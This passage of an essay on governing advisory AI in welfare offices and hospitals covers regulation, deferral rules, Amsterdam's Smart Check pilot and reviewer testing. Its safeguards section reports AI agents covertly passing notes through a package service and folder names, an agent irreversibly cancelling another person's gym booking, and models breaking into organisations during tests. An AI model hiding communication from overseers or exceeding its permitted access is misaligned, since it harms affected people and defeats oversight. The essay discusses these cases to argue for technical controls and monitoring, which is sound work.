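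Another change is harder to defend. According to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, the new guidance drops the earlier discussion of how the level of automation, the risk of automation bias and the urgency of a decision affect whether software merely supports a clinician. The FDA made these revisions without asking for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size. Urgency should still matter under the fourth condition, though, because a doctor with two minutes to act can't independently review much.

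The deterioration score would probably remain a device because it uses repeated measurements of pulse and blood pressure, which may count as a pattern from a signal acquisition system, and because staff have to respond quickly. A score that estimates long-term risk from a patient's notes is more likely to avoid regulation, particularly since the FDA now also declines to enforce the rules against certain prediction software, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness*.

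The FDA has no authority over the fraud score. California has finalised rules on automated decision-making that apply from January 2027, but they bind only businesses, so they don't cover benefits offices.

### Rules for governments' own tools

Under a 2025 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget, U.S. federal agencies must treat AI as high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights or safety. AI can be high-impact even when a person oversees the decision. The agency must then test the system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, and give people a way to appeal.

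A caseworker's signature therefore doesn't exempt the fraud score from the rules. But the agency itself judges whether the score is a principal basis for the decision, and could argue that it is only one of several things caseworkers consider. Its chief AI officer can also waive some of the requirements. The memorandum covers only federal agencies, and state agencies run many American benefit programmes. It would cover a deterioration score in a federal veterans' hospital but not the same software in a private hospital.

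Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds most federal departments, covers technology that "assists or replaces" the judgement of human decision-makers, however much it influences them. A federal benefits office would have to follow the directive once caseworkers started using a fraud score in their decisions, even if they usually disagreed with the score. The directive doesn't cover most hospitals because the provinces are responsible for them.

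Under the Directive, a department must complete and publish an impact assessment, which places the system on one of four levels. The duties grow with the level and include outside review, testing for bias, notice to the people affected and an explanation of the decision. At the two highest levels, where the effects may be hard to reverse, a person must make the final decision.

A familiar weakness of that last requirement is that a caseworker can formally meet it by signing everything. But the Directive would still require her office to test the score and explain its refusals.

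### What an unread signature changes

Suppose the staff using each tool sign whatever it suggests without reading the file. The rules would apply as follows:

| Rule | Fraud score | Deterioration score | Can an unread signature avoid the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Covered | Covered if the effect on the patient is significant | No, if someone can prove it was unread |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Covered because it profiles people | Usually covered as a medical device | No |
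| UK general test | Covered, but automation is allowed with safeguards | Covered if the effect is significant, with stricter limits for health data | No, if someone can prove it was unread |
| FDA device rules | Not covered | Probably covered | Possibly, if the software was meant to be checked and meets the other conditions |
| US federal memorandum | Covered in federal agencies | Covered in federal hospitals | No, if the output is a principal basis |
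| Canadian Directive | Covered in federal departments | Mostly outside its scope | No |

The need for proof is a serious weakness of the European and British data protection rules. A refused claimant sees a caseworker's name on the letter but can't tell whether that person spent half an hour on her file or ten seconds. The office has the logs that would show this, but little reason to look for evidence against itself. The ICO's draft guidance helps by telling organisations to record how a person was involved in each decision. The time spent and the documents opened would be a much better record than a box marked "reviewed", but even they can't show what the caseworker would have decided without the advice.

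The main duties in the AI Act and the Canadian Directive apply to the fraud score because of its purpose, so the claimant doesn't have to prove any of this first. This matters most in offices where advice has gradually become decisive, because the people there may not have noticed the change.

### What the rules cost useful tools

Broad rules can also delay decisions that harm nobody. Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 claims, and software correctly identifies 800 as clearly eligible. Under the wording of Article 22, granting a benefit has a legal effect just as refusing one does, and the ICO treats both as significant in its guidance. If a proper review took half an hour, the office would spend 400 hours checking those 800 claims unnecessarily while people waited for their money. The UK's separate rules for the police cover only decisions with adverse effects. A similar limit for benefits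 would allow automatic approvals while still requiring a person to review refusals, as Medicare's WISeR pilot does, though wrong approvals would still cost public money.

On a ward, human involvement can delay urgent care. A nurse who must approve each page before it goes out might prevent some false alarms, but those do little harm. If she is busy with another patient, the delay could be fatal. It would make more sense to send the pages automatically and require regular checks on the patients whom the software didn't flag.

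The FDA's exemption has a different drawback. It favours software whose reasoning clinicians can follow over software that is more accurate. Suppose a simple score detects 70 of every 100 deteriorations, and a complex one detects 85 with no more false alarms. Even if neither used signals from monitors, the simple score might be the only one to qualify for the exemption. The complex score's developer might have to spend months or years satisfying the FDA, while hospitals went without the more accurate tool. Regulation would at least give hospitals evidence that the complex score works, whereas those that buy the exempt one may have to find out for themselves whether it does.

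The AI Act mainly burdens tools that have little influence on decisions. A small vendor whose fraud score only suggests which files to read first would have much the same paperwork as one whose score determines who is refused. The first vendor might abandon its product, and caseworkers would go back to choosing files by habit or at random, which could be more or less fair than using the score.

Canada's approach handles this better than the others because it covers advice from the start and sets stricter duties when the stakes are higher. A tool that can take away someone's income needs far more checking than one that helps staff schedule interviews. But the approach depends on departments assessing their tools honestly, since each fills in its own questionnaire. An office that wants the fraud score running by the end of the year has a reason to describe its effects as small and easy to reverse.

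## Safeguards in the tool and in the institution

A benefits office can complete its impact assessment truthfully and still refuse people benefits because of bad advice from its software. Much of the risk depends on practical arrangements, such as which cases the software leaves to staff, how long a caseworker has for each file and who can switch the software off. Researchers have rarely studied these arrangements in working offices. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there is little evidence on how public-sector AI behaves in the organisations that use it.

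### Leaving difficult cases to people

If software is likely to be wrong about a case, it can abstain and pass the case to a person. Researchers who study "learning to defer" look for the best rule for deciding when to do this.

Let h be the probability that the software is right about a case and r the probability that a reviewer would be. If the software answers, the expected cost of a mistake is (1 − h) × C_error. If it abstains, the office pays C_review for the reviewer's time and still risks a mistake, at an expected cost of (1 − r) × C_error. Abstaining is cheaper when

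h < r − C_review / C_error.

Suppose a review costs €25 and a mistake costs €500. If the reviewer is always right, the software should abstain whenever it is less than 95% likely to be right. If the reviewer is right 90% of the time, that threshold falls to 85%.

Reviewers also have a backlog. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, assume that reviewers never make mistakes but count the delay that each extra case causes for later ones. The true cost of a review rises as the queue grows. If it rises from €25 to €100, the confidence threshold for skipping review falls from 95% to 80%, and more doubtful answers go out unchecked. Once the queue is full, the software can't pass on any more cases. In their tests with language models, a rule that took account of the queue made no difference until reviewers fell behind, when it made a large one.

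That rule keeps total costs down, but claimants who apply in a busy week get less scrutiny. An office could instead let doubtful cases wait and keep paying people in the meantime.

Offices can easily underestimate the staff hours that abstention requires. If software abstains on 10% of 100,000 cases and each of those takes ten minutes to review, the office needs about 1,667 hours of work, roughly one full-time employee. At half an hour per case, it needs 5,000 hours. If the office doesn't provide those hours, the cases will either pile up or staff will sign them as hurriedly as before.

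Abstention also helps only if the software can identify which of its answers are doubtful. Suppose the software alone would get 10,000 of 100,000 cases wrong, and it passes 10,000 cases to staff, who get 20% of them wrong. If half of the software's mistakes are among those cases, total errors fall to 7,000 (5,000 by the software and 2,000 by staff). If the software picks cases no better than chance, only 1,000 of its mistakes are among them, and total errors rise to 11,000 (9,000 by the software and 2,000 by staff).

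An office may not discover which situation it is in, because nobody checks the software's confident answers. Saketos and colleagues' algorithm therefore assumes that these answers are unreliable until reviews show otherwise. In a run of 100,000 cases, if reviewers had confirmed 100 answers in a row at one confidence level, the algorithm would assume only 87% accuracy at that level. It would need 273 confirmed in a row to assume 95%. Once it stops sending such cases to reviewers, however, it can't detect whether the software later gets worse. Sending a few randomly chosen confident answers for review would help it detect a decline.

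Most of this research uses one model, one person and a rule learned from old data, as *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) points out. It also usually assumes that the person never gets tired. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) mentions a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, more than three times the usual workload. The paper's system counts the cases a reviewer has handled and assigns more cases to the software as the reviewer tires. It outperformed earlier methods on four sets of images, but the tests used a formula to simulate the tired reviewer. A hospital could also limit how many cases each radiologist reads.

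Scientist AI's guardrail withholds answers based on their risk of harm rather than their uncertainty, so it can release a very uncertain answer that seems harmless. Bengio and colleagues say that a withheld answer can trigger a safe fallback, but the hospital has to provide that fallback, which on a ward at night means a doctor who is free to come.

### Limiting what the software can say, remember and reach

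Restricting what a tool can output guards against persuasion and against advice that already contains the decision. The fraud software, for example, could be allowed to print "May payslip missing" but not "deny". Short outputs also leave less room for the many claims that seem to have made the AI persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. But people may follow even a very short output. VioGén gives a single risk level, and Spanish police nearly always keep it.

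Scientist AI's Predictor is meant to keep no memory between cases. This hinders long schemes and stops a suspicion about one claimant from affecting the next. The evidence for this safeguard is mostly theoretical, and a recent incident shows how it can fail. *AI Safety* describes OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests. In May 2026 they discovered that they could leave notes for one another in a service that installs software packages. OpenAI later rebuilt the service, which erased the notes, and the agents started again by writing messages in folder names. So a ban on memory has to cover every place where the system can write. If a hospital's model needs a patient's history, the hospital can keep that history in the medical record, where staff can read it, and supply it with each question.

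Software that scores claims for fraud needs a credential, such as a password or key, to read the claims, but it doesn't need one that lets it stop payments. Without that second credential, a program that turned scores into refusals would fail at the payment system, provided that system checks who is making the request. *AI Safety* describes how an Australian asked an AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on a gym's waiting list. The gym's booking software didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, so the agent removed the person at the front of the queue. It couldn't restore the booking afterwards.

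In another incident, Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Instructions therefore can't replace technical limits. All these cases involved agents, and a system that only produces a score couldn't have done any of this, but the cases are relevant to a clinic that buys a general-purpose assistant and uses it only for advice.

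Requiring separate approval for every new connection guards against gradual drift. Someone outside the project signs off before the software can reach another system, and a log records the date, the purpose and whether the software can change anything there. In the clinic that handles 60 renewal requests a day, this would catch the step at which the software starts sending orders to the pharmacy, but not the "approve" button, because the doctor who clicks it uses her own credentials. A log also helps only if someone understands what it shows. OpenAI staff noticed some of the agents' unauthorised communication in May but didn't recognise its significance until a wider investigation in July.

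### Assurance for the model and for the system

*AI Safety*, by Qinghua Lu of the Australian research agency CSIRO and Yoshua Bengio, combines protections at two levels. At the model level, a supervisor such as the Scientist AI Predictor estimates what an action would lead to. At the system level, ordinary software controls permissions and connections, and independent checks verify, for example, that the action affects the right target. The surrounding software can then allow the action, send it to a person, ask for a different plan or switch to a safe fallback. A separate monitor receives a one-way copy of everything the system does, so the system can't alter the monitor and is less likely to detect it.

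Applied to hospitals and benefits offices, the two levels would deal with different failures:

| Failure | Model level | System level |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor keeps the version that recovers the most money | Rules for training and selection forbid it | Little help |
| Someone connects the fraud score to the payment system | No help | The payment system rejects the request |
| The model underestimates the danger of a drug | The supervisor may share the error | A separate drug database may catch it |
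| Caseworkers sign whatever the software suggests | No help | Risky cases go to a person, perhaps the same caseworker |

Lu and Bengio present the two levels as complementary but don't report testing them together. For advisory tools, the most serious gap is in the last row. The design sends difficult decisions to people and collects their corrections as evidence, but it has no way to check whether those people would notice a mistake.

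### Deciding before seeing the advice

An office can require caseworkers to record their own decisions before the software shows its suggestion, to try to keep the suggestion from shaping how they read the file. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think before they accept an answer.

In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues had participants choose healthier replacements for ingredients in meals with an AI's help. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with ordinary AI advice and explanations, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than others. Choosing ingredients is very different from making a decision about someone's income. A vendor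 that keeps the design its users like best would also tend to remove this safeguard.

The dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues is less encouraging, since answering first didn't stop physicians from giving up many correct answers.

A hurried caseworker can get around the rule that she decide before seeing the software's suggestion by typing "grant" for every file and then changing it to match the suggestion. The office could detect this from the record of first answers, since nobody honestly grants every claim. The record is useful even if deciding first does little to prevent deference, because the office can see how often she changes her decision after seeing the software's suggestion. The office could then check whether those changes were improvements.

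### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In a silent trial, an organisation runs software on real cases but doesn't act on the results. The trial can show that a model which did well on old records does badly on the people it will assess. Amsterdam ran something close to a silent trial before it used Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate.

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, hoping to investigate fewer people and find a larger share of faulty applications. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the developers trained it on 3,400 past investigations. They used 15 characteristics, left out gender, nationality and age, and chose a type of model whose reasoning staff could follow. According to Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official public entry, when the model flagged an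 application, one employee checked whether it needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision. The city also wrote instructions and trained staff to keep them from trusting the model too much.

For the trial, investigators re-examined flagged applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The developers reweighted the training cases until most of that gap disappeared. The city also examined its caseworkers' own choices, which few organisations do, and found the opposite bias, with caseworkers wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

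In 2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. Now the model, too, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. It sent more people for investigation instead of fewer, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. According to Gemeente.nu's *Amsterdam gestopt met AI-pilot voor bijstandsaanvragen*, only half of the applications the model selected were really suspect. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot.

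The silent trial was worthwhile because it revealed the first bias before it harmed anyone, but it didn't predict the second. Some of the reversal may have been due to chance. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 10% of the men, the gap would be 2.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about three points. A city that wants to detect a bias of this size needs to run a longer pilot or accept the risk of stopping a fair model.

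Staff don't seem to have accepted the model's flags automatically, since they judged half of them unfounded. But a wrongly flagged applicant may already have had to hand over bank statements or receive a home visit. The accounts disagree on whether anyone screened the pilot applications without the model. According to the Pulitzer Center's article, a person reviewed the same applications, while Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two. Without that comparison, nobody could calculate how much difference the model had made.

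In March 2022, the city's Participation Council, which includes benefit recipients and their advocates, had asked the city to abandon the project. The council argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city made some changes in response, including removing age from the model, but continued the project. A silent trial can't settle an objection like this, because the council doubted that the city should score applicants at all.

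### Planting errors to test reviewers

A silent trial doesn't test the people who will use the advice, so an office can also put made-up files with wrong advice into the normal queue and count how many its caseworkers catch. Airport security staff face a similar test when software adds fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags.

If an office plants 200 errors and caseworkers catch 60% of them, the 95% confidence interval is about ±7 percentage points. That is precise enough for the office to judge whether its review works. The office can't judge individual caseworkers this way, because if 20 of them split the errors evenly, each sees only ten, and the margin for one person is about ±30 points.

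The catch rate alone can mislead, because a caseworker who rejected all advice would catch every error. A better test gives each of 200 made-up files to two caseworkers, showing one "deny" and the other "grant". One of them always has the wrong advice, so the office can measure how many errors its staff catch. It can also measure the advice effect to within about ten points. At half an hour per reading, the 400 readings take 200 hours. Repeating the test every year would show whether staff were checking less as they got used to the software.

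The trial in Pakistan shows that the method works in research, and Allegheny County's faulty scores were an accidental version of it. But nobody has yet shown that routine testing improves an office's decisions. Planted errors may also be easier to notice than real ones, such as a plausible misreading of one payslip. If staff learn to recognise the test files, they will read only those carefully before signing.

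Hospitals have less freedom to test doctors by planting errors in the tool's advice, because they can't give a doctor wrong advice about a patient who is waiting for treatment. They can use old scans or written cases instead, but doctors may recognise these as tests. Hospitals can also withhold the tool's advice in randomly chosen cases, which avoids planting errors but shows only the effect of having the tool.

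### Time, practice and appeals

If caseworkers miss too many planted errors, the office's first remedy is probably more time. Protected review time means that a manager can't assign other files during the half hour set aside for a refusal. Earlier research linked time pressure to greater reliance on decision aids, but that doesn't prove that more time reduces that reliance. Even with half an hour, a caseworker who has no access to a claimant's payslips can't check whether one is missing. The office could test the effect of the extra time by giving it to half of its staff and planting the same errors for everyone.

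Doctors can practice without the tool to maintain their skill, but occasional practice may not be enough unless someone also tells them what they missed. The Polish doctors whose detection rate in colonoscopy fell were still working without the software on some days. A hospital could have a colleague review recordings of the unassisted procedures, though nobody has tested whether this would preserve the skill.

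An appeal can correct a wrong refusal after the earlier checks have failed. The person who hears it should decide before seeing the score. She also needs the claimant's evidence and the power to restore payments quickly.

Appeals can fail as a safeguard when people have trouble filing them, as in South Africa. In 2022 the government made applications for its Social Relief of Distress grant online-only and in many cases treated the results of automated checks on bank accounts and government records as final. allAfrica's *Governments Shouldn't Rely On AI to Decide Who Gets a Social Grant* reports that appeals were also online-only, though the grant was for people with no income. The number of recipients fell from 16 million to 5.6 million. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the rules unconstitutional, including those authorising the automated checks, and the government appealed.

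Even a fair appeals process doesn't help people who don't use it. An office can find some of the mistakes that affect them by having someone who hasn't seen the scores review 200 randomly chosen refusals a year. This takes another 100 hours.

### Owning the cut-off and knowing when to stop

Each cut-off should have a named owner who explains it in writing and reviews it when circumstances change, so that someone has chosen the number deliberately. Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56. More than half of its training cases were worth investigating, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of ordinary recipients. If the two groups had differed only in that rate, an ordinary recipient who scored 0.56 would have had about a 9% chance of being worth investigating. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the cut-off was too low in the pilot and says the city could easily have raised it.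 An owner would have been responsible for checking this before the pilot began, but would have needed the necessary data and the authority to change the number.

A stopping rule states in advance which results will end the use of a tool. It helps prevent people from continuing a project just because they have already spent a lot of money on it. Amsterdam had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 on consultants, and some of the team wanted roughly another year to improve it. Stopping was probably easier because the city had made it a condition of success that the tool show no bias in live use, and because the politician who made the decision hadn't helped develop the model.

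"No bias" is too vague for a stopping rule, because which group seems to be treated worse can depend on the measure. The first version of Smart Check flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants and 35% of Dutch ones, so it seemed biased against non-Dutch applicants. But 40% of the flags on Dutch applicants were mistaken, compared with 33% of those on non-Dutch applicants, so by that measure it treated Dutch applicants worse. The city had chosen a third measure, the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, which was 18% for non-Dutch applicants and 14% for Dutch ones.

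Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that selects Universal Credit claims for review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that the department would consider alternatives if the model didn't perform as expected. That promise doesn't specify what counts as poor performance or who would decide.

A firmer rule might suspend the fraud score if independent reviewers reverse more than 20 of the 200 refusals they re-examine. If the true error rate were 5%, the office would almost never suspend the score by mistake. If it were 15%, the office would fail to suspend the score only about 3% of the time. The office also needs a fallback for when the score is suspended. Amsterdam returned to relying on its caseworkers, even though its own analysis had found their choices biased. It postponed its promised report on that bias several times.

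### The smallest set worth having

A tool is low-stakes if its mistakes do little harm and someone can soon correct them, as with software that reminds a caseworker to ask for a payslip. The fraud score is high-stakes when it recommends refusing a claim. The deterioration score is harder to classify because its false alarms do little harm, but a patient it misses may die. The hospital can therefore treat it as low-stakes only while nurses keep making their usual rounds.

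| Safeguard | Low-stakes tool | High-stakes tool | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credentials for acting, and separate approval of new connections | Yes | Yes | Incidents with agents show the danger; untested in hospitals and benefits offices |
| Silent trial | Yes | Yes | Found one bias in Amsterdam but didn't predict the next |
| Named owner of the cut-off, with a written stopping rule | Yes | Yes, and someone outside the project decides | Amsterdam stopped its pilot; numerical limits are untested |
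| Protected time to read every refusal or other harmful decision | No | Yes | Time pressure increases reliance on advice; adding time is untested |
| Yearly test with planted errors that also measures the advice effect | No | Yes | Works in research; untested as a routine |
| Appeals and random re-examination by people who haven't seen the score | An ordinary complaint is enough | Yes | Untested |

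Abstention isn't in the minimum set of safeguards, because in a high-stakes office a person reads every refusal anyway. It becomes essential if the software starts to decide some cases alone. Having staff decide before they see the tool's advice is optional until there is better evidence that it helps. Practice without the tool can wait while most staff still remember how to work without it, but the hospital or office should plan it before those staff retire.

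Most of the staff time these safeguards require goes to reading files. If an office handles 100,000 claims a year and the software recommends refusing 20,000, spending half an hour on each of those files takes 10,000 hours. The planted-error test and the random re-examination together add 300 hours. An office that can't spare 10,000 hours could limit the software's refusal recommendations to the number of files its staff have time to read, and otherwise use it only to approve claims or ask for missing documents.
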